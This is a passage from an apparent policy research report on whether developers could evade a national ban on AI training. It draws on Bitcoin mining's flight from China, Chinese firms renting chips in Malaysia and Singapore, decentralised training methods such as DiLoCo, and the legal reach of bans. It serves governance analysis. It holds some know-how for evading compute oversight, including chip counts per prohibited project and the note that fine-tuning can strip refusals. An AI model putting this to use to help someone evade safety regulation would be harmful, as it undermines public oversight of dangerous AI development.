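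Companies can also start building before a ban takes effect. Legislatures often debate a law for a year or more, and developers who expect a ban can use that time to clear land and order transformers. OpenAI already has a site under construction in Abu Dhabi for ordinary commercial reasons. If the United States banned large training runs after that site opened, OpenAI would not have to wait for construction, though as an American company it could still be subject to the ban.

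## Two cases in which computing moved to escape a restriction

Bitcoin miners and Chinese AI developers have both moved computing abroad because of government restrictions. After China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, many miners shipped their machines to other countries. Alibaba, ByteDance and other Chinese companies have rented chips outside China, mostly in Southeast Asia, because American export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China. Neither case is an exact parallel for moving AI training to escape a prohibition, because mining machines are unusually easy to move and the Chinese developers were not forbidden to train large models.

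### Where the Bitcoin machines went

Bitcoin mining machines guess the answer to a numerical puzzle, and the owner of the machine that finds it first receives new bitcoins. A single machine rarely wins, so miners join pools, which combine their guesses and split the reward according to the work each miner has done. The hashrate is the number of guesses that all the machines make each second, measured in exahashes per second (EH/s). One exahash is a billion billion guesses.

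The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research group at the University of Cambridge, uses the internet addresses that mining pools record to estimate where the machines are. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) describes a sample of four pools with about 37% of the world's hashrate. Miners can distort the results by connecting through another country.

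The table gives each country's share of the world's hashrate. Most of the figures come from Rauchs and from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). The rest come from press reports of the same data in CoinDesk (*China Can't Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining*, 2022), the South China Morning Post (*China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year*) and Verdict.

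| Month | China | United States | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| April 2021 | 46% | 16.8% | 8.2% |
| June 2021 | 34.3% | 21.8% | – |
| August 2021 | 0% | 35.4% | 18.1% |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 27.7% | 17.7% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 37.8% | 13.2% |

In May 2021, as the crackdown began, China still had 44% of the world's Bitcoin mining power, or 70.9 EH/s, according to *The Great Mining Migration* (DSHR's Blog, 2021). By July its reported share was zero. But its share had already fallen by almost 30 percentage points before the ban, so some of the later growth elsewhere would probably have happened anyway.

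The world total for Bitcoin mining is more reliable than the map, because researchers can work it out from how quickly the network solves its puzzles, wherever the machines are. Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, reports that the total fell by 38% in June. This was roughly China's share before the ban, which suggests that most Chinese miners switched off their machines. The total hit a low of 57 EH/s on 27 June, had almost recovered by December, and set a record of 248 EH/s in February 2022, within eight months of the ban.

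Much of the equipment left China in shipping containers, and the hashrate recovered as the containers arrived. According to a *Financial Times* count quoted on DSHR's Blog, 14 of the largest mining companies moved more than two million machines out of China in the months after the ban, mainly to the United States, Canada, Kazakhstan and Russia. Some miners rented space in buildings that already had power. BitRiver, a Russian company that houses other people's machines, said it had signed contracts with Chinese customers for over 100 MW that summer, according to The Block's *Latest data shows the US now leads*.

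The largest gains were in the Global North. Between April and August, the United States gained almost 19 percentage points and Kazakhstan about 10. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance suggests that cheap electricity, available space and favourable state laws attracted miners to places such as Georgia, Texas and Kentucky. A miner leaving China could move to a rich country with a stable government, but a developer escaping a ban across the whole Global North could not.

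### Kazakhstan runs short of power

Kazakhstan was the main destination for miners in the Global South, and its reported hashrate peaked at 27.3 EH/s in October 2021. Repeated power cuts then forced miners to suspend work, and in January 2022 the government shut down the internet for a week during violent unrest. It also raised taxes on mining and began to pursue unregistered miners.

By January, Kazakhstan's hashrate had fallen only 9%, to 24.8 EH/s, so most miners had not yet left. Its share of global hashrate fell much further because mining grew so quickly elsewhere, especially in the United States. Verdict cites a later estimate from the pool operator BTC.com that put the share as low as 8%.

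Hashrate also fell in other host countries. Russia's fell by about a third between August and January, while its central bank was lobbying to outlaw mining, and Iran's almost disappeared. A country that welcomes displaced computing may change its mind when there are power cuts, which can easily be blamed on the newcomers. A developer with a training cluster would find it harder to move again than a miner would.

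### The mining that stayed in China

China's reported share rose from zero to 22% in a single month. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubts that miners could have found or built so many hidden sites in that time. It thinks many had kept working in China while connecting through foreign servers, and later felt safe enough to use local ones. CoinDesk likewise says the miners lied about their location until the crackdown seemed less frightening.

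The centre's numbers support this. China's reported hashrate rose by about 30 EH/s between August and September, but the world total rose by only about 16, so the reported hashrate of all other countries together must have fallen by about 14. Miners abroad had no obvious reason to switch off so many machines, so most of that 14 EH/s, about an eighth of the world total in August, had probably been in China all along. Some of the growth that the table shows in the United States before September may therefore never have happened.

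The ban still appears to have reduced mining in China. The country's reported hashrate fell by more than half between May and September, and in January 2022 it was only a little over half its May level. Some of the January hashrate probably came from new equipment, so fewer than half of the original machines may have been working there. But nobody has a good count of them. The Block's *New data confirm that many Bitcoin miners kept operating in China* reports that the head of the Cambridge project couldn't say how many miners had unplugged their machines that summer.

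Hidden miners worked at small, scattered sites and often used electricity from outside the public grid. When Jiangsu province searched for them, it found about 4,500 internet addresses linked to illegal mining, about a fifth of which belonged to public institutions, according to a Bloomberg report quoted on DSHR's Blog. Together they used 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 2.4 kW per address, which is about as much as an electric kettle uses.

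A developer could hide a training run of 10²³ FLOP almost as easily, since it needs only two eight-chip machines for three months. Such a developer might not bother to leave the country. A run the size of Grok 4's would be much harder to hide.

### Why mining machines travel better than a training cluster

Before the ban, many Chinese miners already moved their machines from Xinjiang to Sichuan every rainy season to use the cheap hydroelectric power there. Rauchs found that during the 2020 rainy season, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15% to 61%, while Xinjiang's fell from 55% to 10%.

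Each mining machine works independently, so a miner who has shipped a thousand machines can start earning with the first ten and divide the rest among several warehouses that each have a little spare power. The machines need only an ordinary internet connection to reach the mining pool, although a slow one reduces their income slightly. A large training run is hard to divide like this because its chips have to keep exchanging results. The chips may also need an export licence.

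Moving was not simple even for miners. CoinDesk doubts that they could have moved in and out of China as quickly as the map suggests, because most were commercial operators with warehouse leases and complicated electricity contracts.

The theory of regulatory arbitrage predicted that new investment would leave before existing sites did. The Bitcoin case is a partial exception, because the existing equipment was valuable, portable and useless under the new law. An AI developer's chips are also portable, but after a ban on training, the developer could still use them in the same country to run models that had already been trained.

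### Training in Singapore and Malaysia

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for the Chinese market, but in April 2025 Washington also restricted one of these, the H20. Jacobs, in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, relays a *Financial Times* report that Chinese companies then steadily moved their training abroad. According to people with direct knowledge of the work, Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in data centres in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia.

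The Chinese companies leased computing in these data centres from non-Chinese operators, who could buy Nvidia's best chips because their countries were not subject to the same restrictions. A data centre executive in Singapore called this "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers.

It is less clear how much of the training was done abroad. The sources told the *Financial Times* that portions of the large training runs took place there. Tan (2026) says in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have relied mainly on chips in Southeast Asia to train their most advanced models.

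Chinese companies increasingly run the finished models in China on Chinese chips. A developer could get around a ban that covers only training in the same way, by training a model abroad and running it at home.

DeepSeek was reportedly an exception and kept training in China. Jacobs says it had bought a large stock of Nvidia chips before the most recent restrictions. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* cites a report in *The Information* that DeepSeek was using thousands of smuggled chips. Both could be true. In either case, DeepSeek stayed because it had chips, which would not help a developer whose government had banned the training itself.

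Renting seemed legal for most of this period. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the US Commerce Department had advised that providing computing capacity did not count as exporting, though the legal position of Chinese customers was less clear. In November 2026 the department issued a rule requiring licences for large rentals of this kind.

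### The Aolani cluster

ByteDance's plans in Malaysia are the best-described example of renting chips on a scale useful for a very large training run. The Decoder, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian firm, on about 500 Nvidia systems containing roughly 36,000 B200 chips. The hardware would probably cost more than $2.5 billion. Aolani said that its customers did not own the chips or have any claim to them.

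Investors set up Aolani in late 2023. A little over a year later, in February 2025, it began leasing H100 chips in Malaysia to ByteDance, one of the world's largest AI developers. The lease began two months before Washington restricted the H20, so that restriction cannot have been ByteDance's only reason for going abroad. ByteDance earns about a quarter of its revenue outside China and has large AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle.

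The chip-day figure calculated earlier for a B200 gives the time that a training run would take on the whole cluster:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (36,000 × 7.8 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 178 days

A run the size of Grok 4's would take about six months on these chips, at the 40% utilisation assumed earlier. ByteDance also wanted to use the chips to serve customers outside China, so they might not all have been available for one run.

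The table shows the same calculation for other reported deals, assuming that all the chips are B200s. Tan describes the INF Tech and Tencent deals, and The Decoder describes ByteDance's talks in Indonesia.

| Customer and deal | Chips | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, in Indonesia | 2,300 | 8 weeks | over 7 years |
| ByteDance, in Indonesia (in talks) | 7,000 | 18 days | 2.5 years |
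| Tencent, from a Japanese provider | 15,000 | 9 days | 14 months |
| ByteDance and Aolani, in Malaysia (planned) | 36,000 | 4 days | 6 months |

Tan argues that INF Tech's 2,300 chips are enough to adapt a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. This is true of the largest models, but by the same calculation, INF Tech could complete a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's in under three weeks if its chips ran as efficiently as assumed. A Shanghai start-up has therefore rented enough computing power in a developing country to train a capable model, and apparently no one in Indonesia or the United States stopped it.

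Most of the reported deals are in Southeast Asia, but Tencent's is with a Japanese company. Chinese developers can also rent in the United States. Tan thinks they prefer other countries because American authorities have more legal and practical power to collect information inside the United States. A developer evading an American safety ban would have the same reason to avoid American data centres, and it would probably be stronger.

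### How much computing Chinese companies rent abroad

Cloud companies do not publish how much of their computing Chinese customers use, so ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates it by adding up known projects, mainly in Southeast Asia. It gives each project a plausible range of chip counts and draws a value from every range many thousands of times, with an allowance for undiscovered projects. The biggest uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and the American company Oracle.

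The table gives ChinaTalk's median estimates for all the computing available to Chinese companies, in H100-equivalents.

| Source | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented outside China | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Chips from Chinese makers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |

The total is about 2.8 million, of which 36% is rented. In a second article, another ChinaTalk author estimated how much computing Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and arrived at almost the same total. The two authors didn't compare results until they had finished, which is mildly reassuring, but the second author admits to a lot of guesswork and says both totals may be wrong. The second estimate also doesn't confirm the rented share, because only the totals agree.

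King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a much wider range, from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. She reached the upper figure by taking all the computing that anyone could rent and subtracting what American developers had reserved, so it is a ceiling more than an estimate. The lower figure comes from reported deals, and she thinks the true number is probably close to it.

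The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, forecasts that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Business Standard repeats this forecast from Nikkei Asia without explaining how the institute reached it. If ChinaTalk is right, the share had already passed a third when its estimate came out. But replacing ChinaTalk's figure for rented computing with King's lower one gives about 27%, close to the forecast. A range of a quarter to a third seems reasonable, although the evidence is largely news reports about the same few projects.

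Smuggling seems to have supplied a comparable amount. The median estimate of smuggled chips in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is somewhat higher than ChinaTalk's, with very wide uncertainty. These chips count as computing inside China, so the rented total excludes them. China's experience suggests that some chips would reach a host country even if governments refused to license their export, but a developer would struggle to gather tens of thousands of them in one place without being noticed.

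### Whether distance hampers training

ChinaTalk says Chinese companies probably can't use their rented computing for large-scale training because of latency, the delay in sending signals over a network. If that were true, the million H100-equivalents would be weak evidence that a developer could move a training run abroad.

A reader objected that the network delay between China and a foreign data centre should not be a barrier to training, and suggested that Chinese rules against exporting user data were a bigger obstacle. The author replied on ChinaTalk that the delay was still a problem, but agreed that the data rules were another large barrier.

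The objection is more convincing, because a training run exchanges most of its data inside the data centre. Light takes a little over 20 milliseconds to travel through a straight glass fibre from Beijing to Johor, and real cables are longer. That would be a serious delay between chips. But a developer in Beijing who rents a whole cluster in Johor sends only instructions and files across the sea, and delaying these by a tenth of a second makes no practical difference.

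Moving the training data takes longer but is still manageable, since the developer needs to send it only once. The 60 terabytes estimated earlier for DeepSeek-V3 would take about 13 hours to send over a 10-gigabit line, or under six days over a 1-gigabit line.

Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly kept moving their training to Singapore and Malaysia, which they would have had little reason to do if the distance had made it impractical. Jacobs also describes the foreign clusters as having fast internal connections comparable to those of leading American developers. These reports come from anonymous sources and don't include measurements of how efficiently the runs worked, so they can't rule out a small loss of efficiency from the distance.

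ChinaTalk's claim makes more sense if it refers to all the rented chips together. They are spread over many data centres in several countries, and a developer could not simply combine them into one cluster. The largest possible training run is therefore smaller than it would be if all the chips were in one place, but each large site can still be useful by itself.

The data rules are a more serious objection. A company that wants to train on its Chinese users' messages may not be able to send them to Malaysia, though it could still use public web pages and other data that the rules do not cover. A European developer moving abroad might have a similar problem with personal data.

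### What a safety ban would change

The move to Singapore and Malaysia took only months because customers could rent chips that were already there. Operators in the region had built this capacity over several years, partly for Chinese customers. As American rules tightened, demand for the best chips fell in China and rose in its neighbours, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

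A Northern developer who needed chips after a ban could use the same data centres, including Malaysia's very large ones. But Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new Southeast Asian capacity under contracts of five to seven years. The developer might have to wait, or pay one of these customers to give up its place. If American restrictions forced the Chinese customers out, however, many chips could become available at once.

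The home government's attitude would be very different under a safety ban. China pressed its companies to use more domestic chips, but it did not forbid them to train abroad, and their engineers could rent foreign clusters without fear of arrest. In the Bitcoin case, the government banned mining but let miners take their machines away. A government that thought a model was dangerous wherever it was trained would probably stop the chips at the border and prosecute people who organised the training from home. ByteDance could openly sign a contract with Aolani, but a developer breaking a safety ban might need to hide its identity from the operator or find one that didn't care.

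The United States also tolerated the renting for a long time. Tan suggests several possible reasons: American companies earned money from it, intelligence agencies could learn from it, and the government could save the threat of a restriction for bargaining with China. None of these would justify letting someone train a model that the United States itself considered too dangerous to build, so if it joined a safety ban, it would presumably act against foreign renting sooner.

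Even so, a government that acts sooner may still act too late. About four years passed between the first controls on AI chips and the rule on remote access, while a training run the size of Grok 4's would take six months on ByteDance's planned cluster. Developers may also see a restriction coming. In November 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese companies were trying to reserve chips abroad because they expected Washington to restrict access (*Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, The Business Times). The remote-access rule came out later that month. A developer who had already rented a large cluster would need only a few uninterrupted months to finish a model and copy it elsewhere.

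## Whether training can be done with less compute or spread over several sites: technical experiments

Few developers could rent a cluster like the one ByteDance planned in Malaysia. A developer who can't get one might train across several smaller sites, wait for better methods to reduce the computing a model needs, or start from a model that someone else has trained and published.

### Why ordinary training needs fast connections

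In ordinary training across several sites, each site holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of a batch of text. It calculates how every parameter should change, and the sites then average these changes, called gradients, before any site starts the next batch. This keeps the copies identical, but every site has to wait for the slowest connection.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long it would take to exchange gradients over the internet when training DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and was trained in about 235,000 updates. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second, the exchange would take eight days for each update and about 5,000 years for the whole run. A 10-gigabit business line would cut the total to about 32 years.

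Companies can buy faster connections between sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes an unbuilt design for a training run 100 times the size of Grok 4's. It would use 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity. The 4,800 km of dedicated fibre between them would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Sending data between the sites would add at most 5% to the training time.

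Each link in that network would need 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. Smaller models need much less. By the same method, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 in 100 days would take about 6 terabits a second, or 3% of MAREA's capacity.

Some developers have already trained across sites. NVIDIA tested this on a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres 1,000 km apart, according to Epoch AI, and Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between neighbouring buildings. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as a run that one company coordinated across many sites. But these companies could afford excellent network connections, which a developer renting space in several Southern countries might not have.

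### Exchanging updates less often

DiLoCo, which researchers introduced in 2023, reduces the need for fast connections. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The sites then compare how far their parameters have moved and take the average:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m)

M is the number of sites, θ_old is the parameters they all started from, and θ_m is the parameters site m has reached. A second optimisation step uses Δ to update the shared model, and each site continues from the result. Epoch AI reports that the researchers found sites could train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. Later versions also compress the updates and send them in pieces while the chips keep working.

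In the original method, one slow or broken site still holds up the rest. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, removed this problem by having a central program combine whatever updates have arrived. They split the training of models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters among eight groups of chips, and the models scored about as well as conventionally trained ones. The method also worked when they mixed two types of Google chip, which could help a developer who has to use whatever hardware is available.

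Google DeepMind (2026) then used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions. The connections ran at 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing data centres can get relatively easily.

Splitting training among several sites makes it less efficient, but how much less is uncertain. From earlier experiments, Epoch AI calculates that splitting a run among eight sites is like having a third less computing power. Google's results look better, but the test scores are an imprecise measure, and a model trained with a third less computing power might score nearly the same.

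The table applies Epoch AI's penalty to a run the size of Grok 4's, using the B200 chip-day figure given earlier. The penalty for 20 sites extends the same trend.

| Sites | Extra computing | Chips per site for 100 days | Power per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 64,000 | 115 MW |
| 8 | 1.5 times | 12,000 | 21 MW |
| 20 | about 1.8 times | 5,700 | 10 MW |

With 20 sites, each would draw about the amount of power at which a site in Mexico or Brazil typically needs its own substation. But the developer would need nearly twice as many chips in total, and chips are hard to get.

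DiLoCo could also help at Nusajaya in Malaysia, where it is unclear whether fast connections join the ten buildings. If they don't, using DiLoCo would lengthen a run of this size from 25 days to about 40, assuming the same penalty.

### The largest runs so far

The experiments above mostly used Google's data centres. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that anyone with suitable hardware could join over the internet. Up to 20 participants, each with at least eight B200 chips, contributed to each update. They trained for 20 minutes at a time, then exchanged updates compressed more than 146-fold. A blockchain system scored the contributions and rewarded useful ones.

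Other groups have divided the model itself, so that no participant has to hold all of it. Pluralis says it trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model this way on more than 1,700 consumer graphics chips. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, claims to have started training a 100-billion-parameter model at about 65% of the speed of an equivalent data centre. Cruz calls the infrastructure "globally distributed", but *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*, from the cryptocurrency trade site TAO Daily, says all the chips are in the United States.

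| Run | Parameters | Hardware and sites | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | up to 14 machines with 8 H100s each | computing 82% of the time |
| Google DeepMind | 12 billion | four US regions | quality equal to ordinary training |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | up to 20 machines with 8 B200s each | computing 94.5% of the time |
| Orion-100B (early stage) | 100 billion | 48 A100s in five US data centres | 65% of data-centre speed |

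Orion-100B is better evidence of training speed than of the ability to produce a finished model. At its reported efficiency, the 48 chips it used would take more than four years to train a 100-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens.

Covenant-72B finished training, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Its chips spent 94.5% of the time computing, but judging by the batch sizes in the paper, they ran at only about 22% of their peak speed overall, similar to EngGPT2. Without interruptions, the whole run would have taken about 80 days.

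The paper's connection speeds are hard to reconcile with its other figures. The stated compression gives an update of about 2 GB for each machine. Uploading that at the stated limit of 110 megabits a second would take over two minutes, but Lidin and colleagues report that the entire exchange took 70 seconds. The limit may have applied to each chip instead of each machine. Each machine would then have needed nearly a gigabit a second, which is still an ordinary speed for a business.

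Covenant-72B was roughly as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 and trained on almost twice as much text. It scored slightly higher (67.1% against 65.6%) on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, and lower on some other tests. According to *ImportAI 449* (2026), people would have been pleased to use the model in 2023 or 2024, but it is a bit old-fashioned in 2026.

Training Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, using the standard approximation of six operations per parameter per token. That is about a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. The gap is probably larger for the newest models, since Grok 4 came out in 2025.

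Decentralised training runs, to which many independent participants contribute, may get closer to the frontier in scale. Epoch AI finds that the compute they use has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen this decade, because participants would struggle to gather enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed only about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at its peak. However, Epoch AI expects that connection speeds won't limit decentralised runs any time soon.

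This forecast is about volunteers and small networks. A company that could rent several large sites would have far fewer participants to coordinate, and GPT-4.5 suggests that training across sites is practical at a much larger scale. According to Epoch AI, companies still prefer a single campus when they can get the power, because long connections can fail and each site needs its own permits.

### What pooling would do for Europe

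In *Pooling Europe's compute*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) asked whether distributed training could help Europe build frontier models. They concluded that it would greatly ease the shortage of power at individual sites, because grid companies are more willing to supply several moderate loads than one enormous one. Different countries could also process the connection requests at the same time.

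They also expect political benefits. More countries would get part of the project, and the European Union already has a joint supercomputing organisation to build on. They still recommend harmonising permits and clarifying how data-protection law applies to training across borders within the Union. Southern countries without shared institutions would presumably find such coordination harder.

A training run spread over several sites is still limited by the total number of chips at those sites. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele put Europe's working capacity at about 123,000 H100-equivalents in early 2026, against 1.4 million in the United States. The American number must leave out many chips, since Epoch AI put the world total above 15 million at around the same time and most of it was in the United States. If the European number is right, those chips together could complete a run the size of Grok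 4's in about four months with no loss of efficiency, or six months with the loss Epoch AI gives for training across eight sites.

For a developer moving to the Global South, pooling chips across sites is therefore most useful where chips already exist but no single site has enough of them. In a country with spare electricity but no chips, spreading training over several sites only makes the sites easier to power.

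### How quickly compute needs fall

Developers keep finding better data, model designs and training methods that achieve the same results with less compute. Estimates of this algorithmic progress range from about a threefold to a sixfold reduction in compute each year, with wide uncertainty. The table shows what these rates would mean for a model that now takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

| Time from now | FLOP at 3 times a year | Chips for 100 days | FLOP at 6 times a year | Chips for 100 days |
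|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5 × 10²⁶ | 64,000 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 64,000 |
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 21,000 | 8.3 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 |
| 2 years | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 7,100 | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 1,800 |

Even at the lower rate, the power needed would fall from 115 MW to about 13 MW in two years. If a developer started building a 100 MW site now, the original model might need only a small part of that power by the time the site opened.

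By then, however, the leading models will also have improved. At fivefold growth a year, the largest training runs will reach about 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and their developers will use the better methods too. A developer with 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have matched the best model of two years earlier, but with less than a two-hundredth of the compute used to train the newest. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* calls having much less compute than competitors a huge handicap, although it notes that DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute.

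A model with a dangerous ability stays dangerous after better models appear, and the compute needed to train one keeps falling. If a ban is meant to prevent that ability, a legal limit set in FLOP would have to fall at the same rate to keep covering models that have it.

A ban could also slow algorithmic progress, because many improvements come from experiments that need a lot of compute, and a broad ban would stop some of those experiments. A developer abroad would have to rediscover any methods that Northern companies had kept secret.

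### Starting from a published model

A developer can avoid most of the computing by downloading an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and training it further. Abungu and colleagues count this route among the reasons that Southern developers matter. However, the systems they worry about outperform the best humans at advanced tasks, can plan, and understand their strategic situation. Further training would have to improve the published model a great deal to produce such a system, unless the model were already close to that level.

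Ordinary fine-tuning takes much less compute than the original training. To turn Covenant-72B into a chatbot, Lidin and colleagues trained it on another 14.8 billion tokens of conversations, mathematics, code and other text. That takes about 6.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, while the original training took about 75 times as much. One machine with eight B200 chips at 40% utilisation could do the fine-tuning in about ten days (82 chip-days), for about $20,000 at the $10 per chip-hour in Carnegie's model of data centre costs.

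Adapting a larger model doesn't necessarily take much more compute. The same 14.8 billion tokens are a thousandth of what DeepSeek-V3 was first trained on, so further training on them would take about 39 chip-days. But the developer would need several machines at once, because the model is too large to fit on one during training.

Fine-tuning made Covenant-72B better at following instructions, and the developers also extended the text it could handle at once from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens. Its MMLU score hardly changed, from 67.1% to 67.4%, although the test conditions differed slightly. This suggests that a short period of further training can change how a model behaves and what it specialises in without adding much general knowledge. Further training can also weaken a model's refusals, which developers usually add in the same way.

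Reinforcement learning can add more ability, especially in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The model writes many solutions, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Epoch AI reports that the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines or groups of machines to train INTELLECT-2, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in this way. Generating the solutions took four times as much computing as the training. Generating solutions is easy to spread over slow connections because each machine can work without waiting for the others.

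These methods still depend on what the original model has learned, so a few hundred chip-days probably won't turn a mediocre model into one ahead of the frontier. Leading developers use much more computing than that for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI expects reinforcement learning and generating artificial training data to take up much of the computing in future 10 GW clusters.

The developer also needs somebody to publish a good enough model. A Northern ban could cover publication, but it couldn't recall copies people had already downloaded.

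### Which prohibited projects still need a large site

The table sorts projects by the computing they would need with current methods.

| Project | FLOP | B200 chip-days | Hardware that would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a published 72-billion-parameter model | 6.4 × 10²¹ | 82 | one eight-chip machine for ten days |
| Train an image generator like Stable Diffusion 3 | under 10²³ | under 1,300 | two machines for under three months |
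| Train a language model like Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 6,100 | eight machines for about three months |
| Train a model at the EU's 10²⁵ threshold | 10²⁵ | 130,000 | 1,300 chips and 2.3 MW for 100 days |
| Train a model the size of Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 6.4 million | one site of 115 MW, or about 20 of 10 MW |
| Train a model five times larger | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 32 million | 320,000 chips and about 570 MW for 100 days |

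Any small cluster could run the first three projects, so the shortage of data centres in the South does little to help enforce a ban on, for example, adapting a published chatbot for fraud. A developer could train a model at the EU threshold on one medium-sized cluster or divide the run among a few smaller sites.

The last two projects still need one very large site or several substantial ones. Distributed training gives the developer more choice about where to put the chips, but would probably require more of them. No published run over ordinary internet connections has come close to this scale.

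Some bans are hard to place in the table because they forbid an ability without setting a size limit. Building a model that helps people make biological weapons might take ten days of fine-tuning if a published model already contained enough knowledge of biology, or a frontier training run if none did.

Epoch AI concludes that by watching large data centres, regulators can control only models too large for decentralised training. As methods improve, decentralised projects will also be able to train more capable models with the same amount of computing. If the computing needed to train a given model fell threefold each year, one that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would in three years need slightly less than Covenant-72B did.

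## Whom a ban reaches abroad, and what host countries allow: the legal texts

Better methods may let a developer train with fewer chips and in more places, but the training may still be illegal under the home country's law. That depends on how the country writes its ban and on what it can do to someone whose machines are abroad.

### Three grounds for applying a law

States usually govern what people do on their soil, whoever those people are. A territorial American ban on AI training would cover a Kenyan company training in Texas but not a Texan company training in Malaysia. The boundary is less clear for training than for coal mining, because an engineer in San Francisco can operate chips in Johor. A carefully written ban could treat sending instructions to those chips as an act committed in California.

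States can also bind their own citizens and companies abroad on the basis of nationality. They normally reserve this power for serious matters, such as bribing foreign officials, but in October 2022 the United States used it to require Americans to get a licence before helping to make advanced chips in China. In response, ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines, ordered its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. A training ban in the same form would still apply to an American engineer who moved to Malaysia but kept their citizenship.

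Some laws instead apply to conduct abroad because of its effects at home. American and European competition authorities fine foreign companies for price-fixing agreements made elsewhere if the agreements raise domestic prices. Other governments dispute this basis for jurisdiction more than territory or nationality, because nearly everything has effects in other countries. Effects-based jurisdiction would suit a safety ban well, since a model that helps people build weapons endangers countries far from the data centre.

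A country can extend its ban to training abroad more easily than it can enforce the ban there. It cannot send its police to Johor. Extradition treaties usually require the act to be a crime in both countries, so a host that permits the training would normally have no duty to hand anyone over. The home government can still fine the parent company, freeze its bank accounts and arrest its managers when they come back. These measures are a serious threat to Microsoft, but a weak one to a start-up that has moved its people and money abroad.

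Measured by investment, American companies run about half of the data centres outside the United States, according to Richardson and colleagues. A foreign subsidiary is legally a company of the host country, but the United States already applies its Cuba embargo to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. It could apply a training ban to them too.

### Which bans a move escapes

The table takes the four things a ban can forbid and assumes that the developer's staff move abroad along with the computing.

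| What the home law forbids | If the law covers only home soil | If it also covers the home country's companies and citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Building data centres | building abroad is legal | building abroad could be an offence, renting would not be |
| Training above a given size | training abroad is legal | training abroad is an offence |
| Making a given kind of system | making it abroad is legal, but bringing it home may not be | making it abroad is an offence |
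| Selling or using a system | selling it at home is still an offence | selling it in other countries could be one too |

The European Union's AI Act is mostly a law of the last kind. Article 5 prohibits putting AI systems on the market, putting them into service or using them for certain practices, including scoring people by their social behaviour, inferring employees' emotions at work, and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. Article 2 applies the Act to any provider who sells in the Union, wherever it is based, and to providers and users outside the Union if the system's output is used there. A company therefore could not sell a German employer a system for detecting employees' emotions, whether it had trained the system in Nairobi or Munich.

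However, the company in Munich would not have broken the Act by training the detector. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The company could apparently build the detector in Munich for customers outside Europe. Article 5 does not restrict training runs, so a developer has no reason to move one to escape it.

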